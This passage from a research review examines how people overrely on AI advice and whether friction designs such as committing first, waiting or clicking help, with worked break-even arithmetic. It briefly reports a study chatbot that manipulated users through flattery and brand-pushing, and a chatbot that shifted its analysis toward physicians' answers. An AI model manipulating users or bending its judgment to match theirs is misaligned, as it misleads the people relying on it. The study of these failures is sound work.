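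Buçinca and colleagues suspected that people weren't examining the explanations closely enough to benefit from them, and that a forcing step might make them look more closely. They predicted that this step would improve decisions when the AI was wrong, and thereby improve overall performance.

### The meal task

Participants looked at a photograph of a meal and tried to lower its carbohydrates without changing its flavour much. They chose an ingredient to remove and then a replacement, each from its own menu of about ten. Someone guessing at random would remove the right ingredient about 10% of the time and get both choices right about 1% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues picked nutrition because laypeople can understand it, whereas judges and doctors are difficult and expensive to recruit.

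Every meal had one ingredient with far more carbohydrates than the others, so there was a clear right answer about what to remove. The best replacement depended on a formula. Buçinca and colleagues used a database of the flavour molecules in 936 ingredients and treated two ingredients as similar if they had many molecules in common. If A and B are the sets of molecules in two ingredients, their similarity is

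F = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

or the number of molecules they share divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. Buçinca and colleagues then ranked the replacements by the harmonic mean of flavour similarity and carbohydrate reduction. This is a kind of average that stays low if either figure is low. A replacement that removed 90% of the carbohydrates but had a flavour similarity of only 10% would score 18%, while one with 50% on both would score 50%. Hardly anyone could work this out from a photograph, so the choice of what to remove is the better test of whether people noticed the AI's mistakes.

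Buçinca and colleagues designed the suggestions in advance, without a real AI model, to control how often they were wrong and in what way. Each suggestion came with a list of the ingredients the AI had supposedly recognised and four possible replacements, with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each. For a quarter of the meals, the simulated AI failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing the next highest, which was low in carbohydrates.

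Suppose the photograph showed chicken, green beans and a large helping of rice. A faulty suggestion would list only the chicken and the beans, and recommend replacing the beans. A participant could catch the mistake by comparing the list with the photograph, so people who stopped to think had a good chance of recognising a wrong answer.

The participants were adults in the United States who worked on Mechanical Turk. They earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes, and the best performer in each batch received a $3 bonus. Of the 260 people who took part, Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 who kept choosing to remove ingredients that weren't on the plate, a sign that they weren't looking at the pictures. They also excluded 12 who had seen only exploratory designs that the paper doesn't cover.

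Each participant answered two blocks of 13 questions and saw a different design in each block. The first question in each block was for practice, and the AI was wrong on three of the other 12.

### The designs

Buçinca and colleagues compared six conditions:

| Condition | What happened |
|---|---|
| No AI | Participants saw only the photograph and the menus |
| Explanation | The AI's suggestion and explanation appeared at once |
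| Explanation with uncertainty | The same, plus the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was unsure |
| On demand | The suggestion and explanation appeared only if participants clicked a button |
| Decide first, then update | Participants answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer |
| Wait | A message that the AI was processing the image stayed up for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared |

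The last three are the forcing designs. Buçinca and colleagues considered the button a light form of forcing, and expected people who had asked for advice to engage with the advice. They also cited evidence that unsolicited advice can provoke resistance when it contradicts what a person already thinks. They hoped the commit-first design would make people curious about why the AI disagreed with them. The delay was meant to give people time to form a hypothesis, which they could then check against the explanation.

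All three count as friction, although a click takes far less effort than a complete answer. None of them includes a question about whether the AI is right, so they differ from accuracy prompts and from the explanations Fazio asked for. They only give people a chance to think about the problem before the AI's answer appears.

### When the AI was wrong

Buçinca and colleagues analysed the two explanation designs as one group and the three forcing designs as another. For the choice of which ingredient to remove, the averages were:

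| | No AI | Explanation designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose another wrong ingredient, AI wrong | – | 27% | 26% |

When the AI gave wrong advice with an explanation, people removed the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people who saw the same meals without any AI. Cognitive forcing raised the figure to 27%, reversing a little under half of the 41-point drop.

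Overreliance fell from 64% to 48%, so people still followed wrong suggestions about half the time. The share of people who rejected the AI's suggestion but chose another wrong ingredient barely changed. It would have risen if forcing had mainly made people suspicious. When people departed from the AI's choice, fewer than a quarter of their answers were correct in the explanation designs, compared with about half in the forcing designs, which is close to the success rate of people working alone. Forcing seems to have let people use knowledge they already had, as premise 2 would predict.

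Another possible explanation is that some people in the on-demand condition never clicked the button, and some in the commit-first condition kept their original answer without considering the AI's. They would have done about as well as people without an AI, but they wouldn't have evaluated any advice.

A rough calculation suggests that forcing did more than make people ignore the AI some of the time, whether it was right or wrong. If that were its only effect, people would have had to ignore the AI in about 46% of cases to raise their accuracy on wrong advice from 8% to 27%. Their accuracy over all questions would then have dropped to about 50%, roughly midway between the 56% that people achieved with explanations and the 42% they achieved alone. It was actually 57%, so people apparently used some judgment, rejecting wrong advice more readily than right advice.

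The result is weaker for the full decision, where participants also had to choose the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 3% to 9%, half the 18% people achieved alone. The share who accepted the AI's entire wrong suggestion fell from 30% to 26%, which could easily be chance. The finding that forcing reduced overreliance is therefore based on participants' choices of what to remove.

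The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another on any measure, but the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference between them. Judging by the number of decisions Buçinca and colleagues analysed, only about 44 people, on average, used each explanation or forcing design, and each person saw just three wrong suggestions. The result therefore doesn't establish that a click, a 30-second wait and a complete initial answer work equally well. The experiment offers evidence for cognitive forcing in general but little guidance on which form to use in an AI assistant.

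### The break-even rule

Across all questions, forcing made no significant difference. People removed the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it, and both groups did worse than the AI, which was right 75% of the time. The 19-point gain on wrong advice applied to only a quarter of the questions, so a much smaller loss on the other three quarters would cancel most of it.

Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right. Let *G* be the number of percentage points by which forcing raises accuracy when the AI is wrong, and *L* the number by which it lowers accuracy when the AI is right. The overall change in accuracy is

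(1 − a) × G − a × L

so forcing improves accuracy only when

(1 − a) × G > a × L

In the experiment, *a* was 0.75 and *G* was 27 − 8 = 19 points. Buçinca and colleagues don't report *L*, but their averages imply a value for it. Overall accuracy combines accuracy on right advice, which counts for three quarters, with accuracy on wrong advice, which counts for one quarter. Accuracy on right advice must therefore have been about

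(56 − 0.25 × 8) / 0.75 = 72% with explanations, and

(57 − 0.25 × 27) / 0.75 = 67% with forcing.

The implied loss of about 5 points is an increase in underreliance, because choosing the right ingredient when the AI is right means agreeing with the AI. It includes cases where people never asked for the advice. Forcing added 4.75 points (0.25 × 19) to overall accuracy and took away 3.75 (0.75 × 5). The net gain of one point matches the difference between 56% and 57%.

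The balance changes with the accuracy of the AI. If the gain and the loss stayed the same, the effect of forcing would be:

| AI is right | Gain from wrong advice | Loss from right advice | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 9.5 points | 2.5 points | +7 points |
| 75% of the time | 4.75 points | 3.75 points | +1 point |
| 90% of the time | 1.9 points | 4.5 points | −2.6 points |
| 95% of the time | 0.95 points | 4.75 points | −3.8 points |

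The break-even point for the AI's accuracy is G / (G + L), or about 79%. With an AI only slightly more accurate than the simulated one, forcing would have slightly lowered overall accuracy instead of slightly raising it. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same forcing would lower it by about 4 points. For the full decision, including the replacement, the gain was 6 points and the implied loss again about 5, which puts the break-even point lower, at about 56%. Overall accuracy on that decision was slightly lower with forcing, at 33% against 35%, though this difference was not significant either.

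These figures show how the rule works, but they aren't precise enough to guide a real design. Rounding alone could put the implied loss anywhere from about 3 to 7 points. The overall averages also have standard errors of about 2 points each, so the true loss could be zero or more than ten points. If it were zero, forcing would raise accuracy at any error rate. The gain and the loss could also change with a better AI. People who rarely see an AI make a mistake may check its answers less carefully even when something forces them to pause, which would reduce the gain. They may also be less inclined to reject good advice, which would reduce the loss.

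The rule also explains how forcing could make people more discerning without making them more accurate. With explanations, people followed the AI in about 72% of the cases where it was right and 64% of those where it was wrong, a gap of 8 points. With forcing, they followed it in about 67% and 48% of those cases, a gap of 19 points. On the measure used for sharing discernment, forcing more than doubled people's ability to separate good advice from bad. But that measure gives right and wrong answers equal weight, while people in the experiment received three right answers for every wrong one.

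Accuracy may be the wrong thing to maximise if some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose that accepting a wrong suggestion is *k* times as costly as rejecting a right one. The condition becomes

k × (1 − a) × G > a × L

With the experiment's figures and an AI that is right 95% of the time, forcing is worthwhile once *k* exceeds 5. A hospital might well think that following a bad drug recommendation is more than five times as harmful as overlooking a good one, but someone asking an AI for a recipe probably wouldn't think that about a bad recipe.

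Designers could also use forcing only where the AI is most likely to be wrong. Buçinca and colleagues suggest this, partly because participants found the forcing designs more complex. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time overall but only 60% of the time on its least certain tenth of answers. Forcing on every answer would reduce accuracy by nearly 4 points. Forcing on the uncertain tenth alone would improve accuracy on those answers by 0.4 × 19 − 0.6 × 5, or 4.6 points. This works only if the AI's uncertainty predicts its mistakes well, because forcing would not apply to answers that are confident but wrong.

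### Tests in which forcing did not help

Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a single low-stakes task. They expected the results to generalise, because experts making critical decisions also rely on mental shortcuts. *Impacts of Cognitive Forcing and Need for Cognition* (Vejandla, Ray and colleagues, 2026) tested cognitive forcing in a far more serious setting, where 373 participants made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric cases with the help of AI recommendations. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reports that three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias from the recommendations, particularly among people low in Need for Cognition.

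One possible reason is that people had less evidence to check the AI's advice against. In the meal task, they could see the missing ingredient in the photograph, but a description of a patient doesn't show whether that person will become violent. Bias is also hard to spot by pausing over a single recommendation. If an AI overstates the danger from one group of patients, its advice may look reasonable each time, and people can see the pattern only by comparing many patients. If this explanation is right, premise 4 has a limit, because forcing can't help people reject a wrong answer they can't recognise. But a null result with 373 people could also mean that the interventions were too weak, or that their effect was too small to detect.

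Another experiment on mental health emergencies suggests that changing the advice itself can work. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical or police help. Without AI advice, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often in emergencies involving African-American or Muslim men. When the same kind of AI flagged a feature of the situation instead of recommending an action, people kept to their original, unbiased decisions. The flag left people to draw their own conclusions, as a commit-first design tries to do, but it wasn't friction because it added no step or delay.

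Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested forcing in a conversation with an AI. They gave 150 people two tasks, planning a trip and doing research for a work presentation, with a chatbot that sometimes used manipulative tactics, such as flattering them or pushing a particular brand. A separate program, shown as a cartoon dog on the screen, monitored the conversation. One group received a warning when the program detected manipulation. A second group also had to write a response, which was the forcing step. Two more groups learned about manipulation beforehand, one with a forcing step and one without, and a control group received no help.

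The control group followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. The group that received only the warning followed 53.7%, the only significant reduction in the experiment. The group that also had to write a response followed 63.0%, which didn't differ significantly from either other group. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment can't show that requiring a response weakened the warning, but it gives designers a reason to test a simple warning on its own before adding a required response.

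Cognitive forcing may even backfire in some settings. *Who Does What?*, an article on the roles language models play in human decisions, cites research in which it may have worsened automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. The article also mentions alert fatigue among physicians, who can become so used to interruptions that they stop paying attention to them.

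## Committing to a judgment before seeing the AI's answer

The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues was too small to show whether a commit-first design works better than a click or a wait. Other researchers have studied the design separately, some with doctors and radiologists, and their results only weakly support premise 4. In the study that shows the pattern most clearly, people who committed first accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers but also fewer of its right ones.

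### Why the order might matter

The argument for committing first is based on anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or opinion one sees. A radiologist who sees the AI's finding before studying the X-ray may look mainly for signs that confirm it. A radiologist who records a judgment first has to look at the evidence without being influenced by the AI's answer. Committing first also reveals disagreements with the AI, because people who see its answer straight away may never find out that they would have said something else.

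But a first answer can become an anchor too. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) lists several reasons people find it hard to revise a decision: they have already put effort into it, they dislike admitting a mistake, and they favour evidence that fits what they think. Reopening a finished case also takes effort, much like returning to a task after an interruption.

Someone who is unsure may also make the opposite mistake and abandon a correct answer on learning that a supposedly accurate AI disagrees. Committing first doesn't prevent this, because seeing the disagreement doesn't show which answer is wrong.

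### Keeping or switching

The right answer to the wedding question is 24 tables. If a person and an AI disagree and one of them is right, there are four possible outcomes:

| First answer | AI's answer | Person keeps the first answer | Person switches to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 23 | Correct self-reliance | Overreliance |
| 23 | 24 | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

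*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses these four outcomes, which come from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues. Incorrect self-reliance is a form of underreliance. The outcomes yield two rates, both ideally 100%: how often people keep a right answer when the AI is wrong, and how often they give up a wrong answer when the AI is right.

Many researchers report a simpler figure, the switch fraction, which is the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. It measures how much people rely on the AI, but not how well. Suppose Ana and Ben each disagree with an AI on 30 questions, and the AI is right on 18 of them and wrong on 12. Both switch 12 times, a switch fraction of 40%. Ana switches on nine of the questions where the AI is right and three where it is wrong, and gains six correct answers overall. Ben switches on six of each,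 so his number of correct answers doesn't change.

For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, the share of the distance to the AI's figure that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If someone first puts a risk at 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, they have given the advice a weight of 0.5.

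All these measures are easiest to calculate when people have recorded a first answer, so many studies of reliance make everyone commit first and vary something else. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue, both before and after AI advice, to test whether people relied on the AI differently if its training data contained too many dengue cases. Every participant committed first for every patient, so the study can't show what effect that had. Committing first may have made people less willing to follow the AI, in which case the study would understate how much people rely on an AI that answers immediately.

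Even the first answers may not be fully independent of the AI. Von Felten and colleagues realised after registering their plan that repeated contact with the AI could influence how people judged later patients before seeing its advice. According to *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), some experiments on AI explanations show the AI's suggestion immediately while others ask for a decision first, and the effect of this choice is not entirely clear. Measuring it requires comparing people who commit first with people who don't.

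### Early comparisons

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports such a comparison, run on Mechanical Turk. Participants read short profiles of 40 people and estimated a risk for each. In one task, 1,156 participants estimated how likely criminal defendants were to miss their trial or be arrested before it. In the other, 732 estimated how likely borrowers were to default on a loan. Green and Chen randomly assigned participants to one of six conditions. Some worked alone, some saw a statistical model's estimate at once, and some made their own estimate before seeing the model's and then answered again.

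Each estimate earned a score of 1 − (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the estimated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives a 30% risk of default to a borrower who repays the loan scores 1 − 0.3², or 0.91. The average scores were:

| | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People who saw the model's estimate at once | 0.774 | 0.802 |
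| People who committed first: first estimate | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| People who committed first: final estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Committing first produced the best human scores in both tasks, by small but statistically significant margins. Most of the improvement over people working alone appeared in participants' first estimates, made before they saw the model's estimate for that case. Green and Chen attribute this to training. Participants seem to have learned to guess better by seeing the model's estimate after each guess. This is a real benefit, but not the one expected from premise 4, because people who committed first gave the model no more weight when its estimate was good than when it was bad.

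The design also reduced a racial bias. When people saw the model's estimate at once and it was higher than people's usual estimate, they gave it a weight of 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white ones. With commit-first, this gap shrank from 0.38 to 0.07. Part of the drop may come from how Green and Chen calculated the weights, since they used people's own first estimates for the commit-first group and the average estimate of people working alone for everyone else. But the gap also shrank by about three quarters on a second measure, which compared only final estimates with the model's.

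Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to examine 40 X-rays of dogs and decide whether each showed any of 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray. The other eight first recorded their own diagnoses, then clicked a button to reveal the AI's assessment and could revise their answers.

The AI put a red triangle beside a finding if its confidence was at least 60%. Radiologists who saw the triangles at once reported 71% of the marked findings, compared with 65% for those who committed to a judgment first. The difference was larger near the cut-off. Radiologists who saw the AI's answers at once reported 20% of findings just below 60% confidence and 48% of those just above, while those who committed first reported 25% and 40%. The AI's confidence was almost the same on either side of the cut-off, so the triangle itself probably accounts for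 much of the larger jump among radiologists who saw it at once.

Committing first did weaken the anchor, then, but it made radiologists less likely to agree with the AI whether or not it was right. For the findings on which experts usually agree, and where the correct answer is therefore most certain, the accuracy of the radiologists was:

| | Saw the AI at once | Committed first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
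| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Committing first gained four points when the AI was wrong and lost two when it was right, so by the break-even rule it is worth doing only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. This AI was wrong about 6% of the time across all findings. Overall accuracy was 90% when radiologists committed first and 91% when they did not. The study had only 19 radiologists, so all of these differences are uncertain.

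The radiologists who committed first revised only 70 of their 10,560 judgments, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. Compared with those who saw the AI's answer at once, they rated the AI as less useful and were less inclined to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Committing first didn't take longer, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people who saw the AI's answer at once may have spent more of that time considering its assessments.

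### A failing AI and 40 heart sounds

Those radiologists worked with an AI that was nearly always right. Committing first should be more valuable if an AI starts to fail, because a doctor who keeps forming independent judgments can compare them with the AI's answers. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this idea in a randomised study, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (November 2026).

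Schlicker and colleagues recruited 48 participants in Germany: 18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors still working under supervision and 11 experienced doctors. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, with two visual displays of the sound, and classified each recording as normal or abnormal. Half were abnormal. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but they had scripted its answers to be right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

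Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before hearing the recording and then gave their own. The other half listened, classified the sound and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI's answer, could replay the recording as often as they liked, and classified it again. Everyone rated their trust in the AI after every fifth recording.

Committing first gave no overall benefit. Averaged over both groups, accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where guessing would have produced about 50%. In that last block, participants who saw the AI's answer first were right 64.6% of the time, compared with 52.1% for those who committed first. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted that the group that committed first would do better.

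The commit-first group's first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the start, so the participants could still hear the difference between a normal and an abnormal heart. But the AI was wrong about every recording in the last block. Since there were only two possible answers, anyone who disagreed with it was right, and anyone who then switched to its answer gave up a correct diagnosis by overrelying on it. Participants could have matched their unassisted accuracy by ignoring the AI.

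Their confidence may explain why. Participants' confidence in their first answers fell over the session, and sooner than their trust in the AI, even though their accuracy didn't fall. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants who kept disagreeing with an AI they believed to be 96% accurate began to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Committing first had made the disagreements visible, as its supporters hope, but participants drew the wrong conclusion from them. After the experiment, only three people in each group mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 42% of those who had seen its answers first and 33% of those who had committed first said they had noticed a decline.

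The result is evidence that committing first doesn't reliably protect people from a failing AI, but weak evidence that the design does harm. The 12.5-point gap in the last block is little more than one recording in ten. Judging by how much individual scores varied, its standard error is about 7 points, so the gap could be chance. But the test of whether the two groups changed differently across the four blocks was significant (*p* = .037).

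In the last block, Schlicker and colleagues also deliberately paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong. They therefore can't separate the effect of this mismatch from that of the AI's errors. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results, although the steady accuracy of the first answers suggests that tiredness wasn't the main cause. Real malfunctions are likely to be subtler than a fall from 90% to zero within 40 cases, and real doctors would know more about the patient.

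Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful human oversight of an AI. The first is that the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, and the second is that they do no worse than the person alone. In the first block, participants failed the first standard because they lowered the accuracy of an AI that was right 90% of the time. In the remaining blocks, they failed the second standard.

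### Committing before consulting a chatbot

The AI systems in these experiments gave a label or a number, whereas a chatbot gives reasons and can respond to the user's reasons, which might make it easier to work out who is right. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it matters who answers first, with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. The physicians worked through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps.

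Twenty-seven physicians could use the chatbot from the start. The other 43 first answered with ordinary resources such as medical databases and Google, then pasted the case and their answers into the chatbot. The chatbot gave its own analysis and summarized where it matched the physician's answers and where it differed. The physicians could then revise their answers.

The physicians who committed to a judgment first raised their average score from 75% to 82%. Those who had the chatbot from the start scored 85%, which was not significantly different. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, the chatbot-first group scored 8.9 points higher than the commit-first group, a significant difference. This was one of several secondary comparisons, so the finding needs to be replicated.

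Unlike the radiologists, these physicians were willing to revise their answers. In the commit-first group, scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. A chatbot that explains where it disagrees may be more persuasive than a red triangle. Revising helped here because the chatbot was good at the task, scoring at least as well as the physicians who used it. The trial included no deliberately wrong answers, so it can't show whether committing first would have helped physicians resist them.

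The transcripts also showed signs that the physician's answers had influenced the chatbot's analysis, even though Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case before considering them. Label-giving systems don't have this problem. If a chatbot shifts its answer toward what the user has just written, a user who commits first anchors the AI, and its agreement is no longer a second opinion. A designer could avoid this by having the system produce its answer before it receives the user's, and show it only after the user has committed.

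In everyday chatbot use, there may be no clear moment to commit to a judgment. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* points out that people and chatbots go back and forth, that a reply can be partly right, and that an early suggestion may shape everything the user writes later. The switch fraction doesn't fit such a conversation well. The paper suggests measuring how much a user's draft differs from the final text. This requires a draft, which some experimental chatbots ask for before they reply.

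### Letting someone else settle the disagreement

Committing first leaves the final decision to the person whose answer the AI has just contradicted. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose giving it to somebody else, in a procedure they call a hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person and an AI judge the case separately, and neither sees the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
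3. If they disagree, a second person decides.

Nobody has to judge whether the AI's advice is good. The people involved only need to be good at the task itself.

To test the idea, Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer and bowel lesions, spotting deepfakes, judging news headlines and predicting rearrests. For every possible pair of people who had judged the same case without AI, they worked out what decision the procedure would have produced. They compared these results with the decisions of people who had received the AI's advice in the usual way.

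The procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points. In four of the datasets, some people received explanations along with the AI's advice. The procedure beat advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons and lost in three. All three losses involved fake hotel reviews, which people could barely tell from real ones.

The gain came from the way each method resolves disagreements. Out of every 100 decisions, there were about 21 in which the AI was right and the first person wrong, and 13 in which it was the other way round. People who received advice adopted it in only 34% of the cases where they should have, and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. A second person who hadn't seen the advice agreed with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right, and disagreed in 47% of those where it was wrong. Per 100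 decisions, this works out as:

| | Correct when the first person decides after advice | Correct when a second person decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong (21) | 7.1 | 14.9 |
| AI wrong, first person right (13) | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| All disagreements (34) | 17.5 | 21.0 |

Across these datasets, people stuck with their own answers far more often than they abandoned correct ones. The figures imply that they switched to the AI's answer in only about 29% of disagreements, although the AI was right in most of them.

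Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory, a way of separating how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes, to divide the problem into two parts. If *H* is how often people switch to advice that is right and *F* is how often they switch to advice that is wrong, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The first figure, d′, measures how well people distinguish right advice from wrong, and is 0 if they can't do so at all. The second, *c*, measures reluctance to take any advice, and is positive when people are reluctant. With *H* at 34% and *F* at 20%, d′ is about 0.4 and *c* about 0.6. People were poor at recognising good advice, and they also took too little of it.

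Premise 4 requires an obstacle that raises d′. Applying the same formulas to how often the radiologists agreed with right and wrong AI assessments gives a d′ of about 2.1 for those who saw the AI's assessment immediately and 2.0 for those who committed to their own judgment first. These values are much higher because they include the easy cases, where the radiologist and the AI would have agreed anyway. Committing first mainly made the radiologists less inclined to agree with the AI and barely changed how well they told right assessments from wrong ones.

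The procedure requires a second person whenever the first person and the AI disagree, which happened in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Hospitals could save senior doctors' time by having junior doctors judge first and calling in senior ones only for the disagreements. The procedure did worse than ordinary advice when the second person was a poor performer. It also hasn't been tested with people actually using it. The second judges in the reanalysis didn't know they were settling a dispute, and a doctor who knows that a colleague and an AI have disagreed may judge differently.

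A very accurate AI would leave little for the procedure to improve. The two people overrule the AI only when they both disagree with it. If each person is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, and their mistakes are unrelated, the people rightly overrule the AI in h² × (1 − a) of cases and wrongly in (1 − h)² × a. When people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, they rightly overrule it in 9.8% of cases and wrongly in 7.2%, so accuracy rises to 82.6%. When the AI is right 95% of the time, they rightly overrule it in about 2.5% of cases and wrongly in 8.6%, so it would be better to use the AI's answer unchanged. In practice, people and AI systems often make mistakes on the same cases, which reduces the benefit further.

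In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested harder and more varied questions and found almost no benefit from combining separate human and AI judgments. They collected answers from more than 420 people and from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to questions on subjects such as science, long documents and deception. They used the AI's answer when it was confident and the human answer when it wasn't. This method was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. People were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor predictor of which ones.

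Confidence worked better in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), where people checked the accuracy of sentences written by an AI. Using confidence to choose between the human's rating and the AI's gave more accurate results than either alone. Ten further experiments varied what the AI assistant showed people before they gave their rating. When it showed its verdict and how confident it was, people overrelied on it. When it showed only search results and selected evidence, they didn't, and combining their ratings with the AI's then worked best. As in a commit-first design, people formed their own judgment without seeing the AI's verdict, but here the AI helped them find the evidence.

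## Delays, extra clicks and required questions

Committing first is demanding because the person has to produce a complete answer. Designers have also tried friction that doesn't require a prior answer, such as a wait before the AI replies, a second click to see its answer, an incomplete explanation, or a question about its output. All of these can add time, but the time helps only if people spend it on the problem. During a ten-second wait for an AI to calculate how many tables 190 wedding guests need, a user might work out the number or check a phone.

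### Waiting for the answer

Park (2020), in *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, found that a delay before an algorithm's advice can help people decide when to follow it. The thesis, which follows a 2019 paper by Park and colleagues, describes online and in-person experiments in which participants made simple visual judgments with advice from an algorithm. Some received the advice quickly and others slowly. Those who received it slowly followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. This is better than premise 4 requires, because the delay reduced overreliance without increasing underreliance. In interviews, participants said they used the wait to think about the task and compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

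But Park compared good algorithms with bad ones, and recognising a bad algorithm is different from catching a good one's occasional mistakes. Someone who correctly concludes that an AI is reliable may still accept the one answer in ten that is wrong.

A delay also affects what people think of the system. In *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) report that people trust an algorithm's prediction less when it arrives slowly, but don't trust a human's prediction less for being slow. They suggest that people take slowness as a sign of effort in both cases, but expect prediction to be easy for an algorithm, so they don't see its effort as a sign of quality. A delay that lowers trust in this way would make people more sceptical of both right and wrong advice.

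With chatbots, a longer wait can have the opposite effect. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, gave 240 people a chatbot based on GPT-4o and delayed the first word of every reply by 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The rest of each reply appeared at the same speed for everyone. Half used the chatbot to create something, such as a slogan, and half for advice, such as how to improve an email to a friend.

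The length of the wait made no detectable difference to what people did, including how often they wrote prompts, edited them or copied text. But people who waited only 2 seconds rated the replies as less thoughtful than people who waited 9 or 20 seconds did, and as less useful than people who waited 9 seconds did. Participants often assumed the AI was deliberating, although the researchers were holding back its reply. Few described using the wait to reflect or plan (3.6% by Tan and colleagues' count).

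These tasks had no single right answer, so the experiment couldn't measure overreliance. But the ratings suggest that a delay added to make users more careful may instead persuade them that the AI's answer was carefully worked out.

Evidence from ordinary use is less favourable to delays. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, analysed 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. Heavy demand sometimes slowed the models, so answers of similar length from the same model took different times to arrive. Slower answers did not win more votes, and the estimates rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling of the wait.

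Each doubling of the wait in the first exchange lowered the chance that a visitor would ask a second question by 1.3 percentage points, from a base of a little over 20%. Chen and colleagues found the same tendency in about 4.4 million ChatGPT replies. A delay can reduce the use of an AI without improving how people judge its answers, much as Twitter's retweet prompt reduced sharing without directing it toward more factual outlets.

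The same study shows how strongly presentation can affect those judgments. When a model had already answered a question, compar:IA sometimes showed the stored answer all at once instead of generating a new one word by word. Chen and colleagues found 265 texts that had appeared both ways. The texts won 57% of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. Visitors also called them superficial or incorrect more often when they appeared at once. A delay that holds back an answer and then displays all of it could therefore lower people's opinion of the answer for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In an experiment that included only wrong answers, this effect might look like healthy scepticism.

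### A pause after the advice

A designer can also place the pause after the AI's answer, when the user has something to check. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tests both positions. In one condition, whenever a user's trust in the AI rose above 8 out of 10, the system showed its recommendation, then made the user wait ten seconds before deciding. In another, whenever trust fell below 5, the system displayed a message for ten seconds that the AI was thinking, then showed its recommendation.

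The pause after the advice reduced overreliance and made final decisions more accurate. The wait before the advice, which was meant to stop distrustful users from rejecting good recommendations, improved neither their reliance nor their accuracy. People already looking at a recommendation can spend ten seconds comparing it with the question, while a message about the AI's thinking gives users no new evidence.

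The two pauses differed in purpose and in their users' level of trust as well as in position, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of position. Making a trusting user more careful may be easier than reassuring a distrustful one. The 30-second wait that Buçinca and colleagues tested came before the advice and was one of several designs that, as a group, reduced overreliance. Their participants could study a photograph of a meal while they waited, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for a slogan has little to do until it replies.

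### A second click

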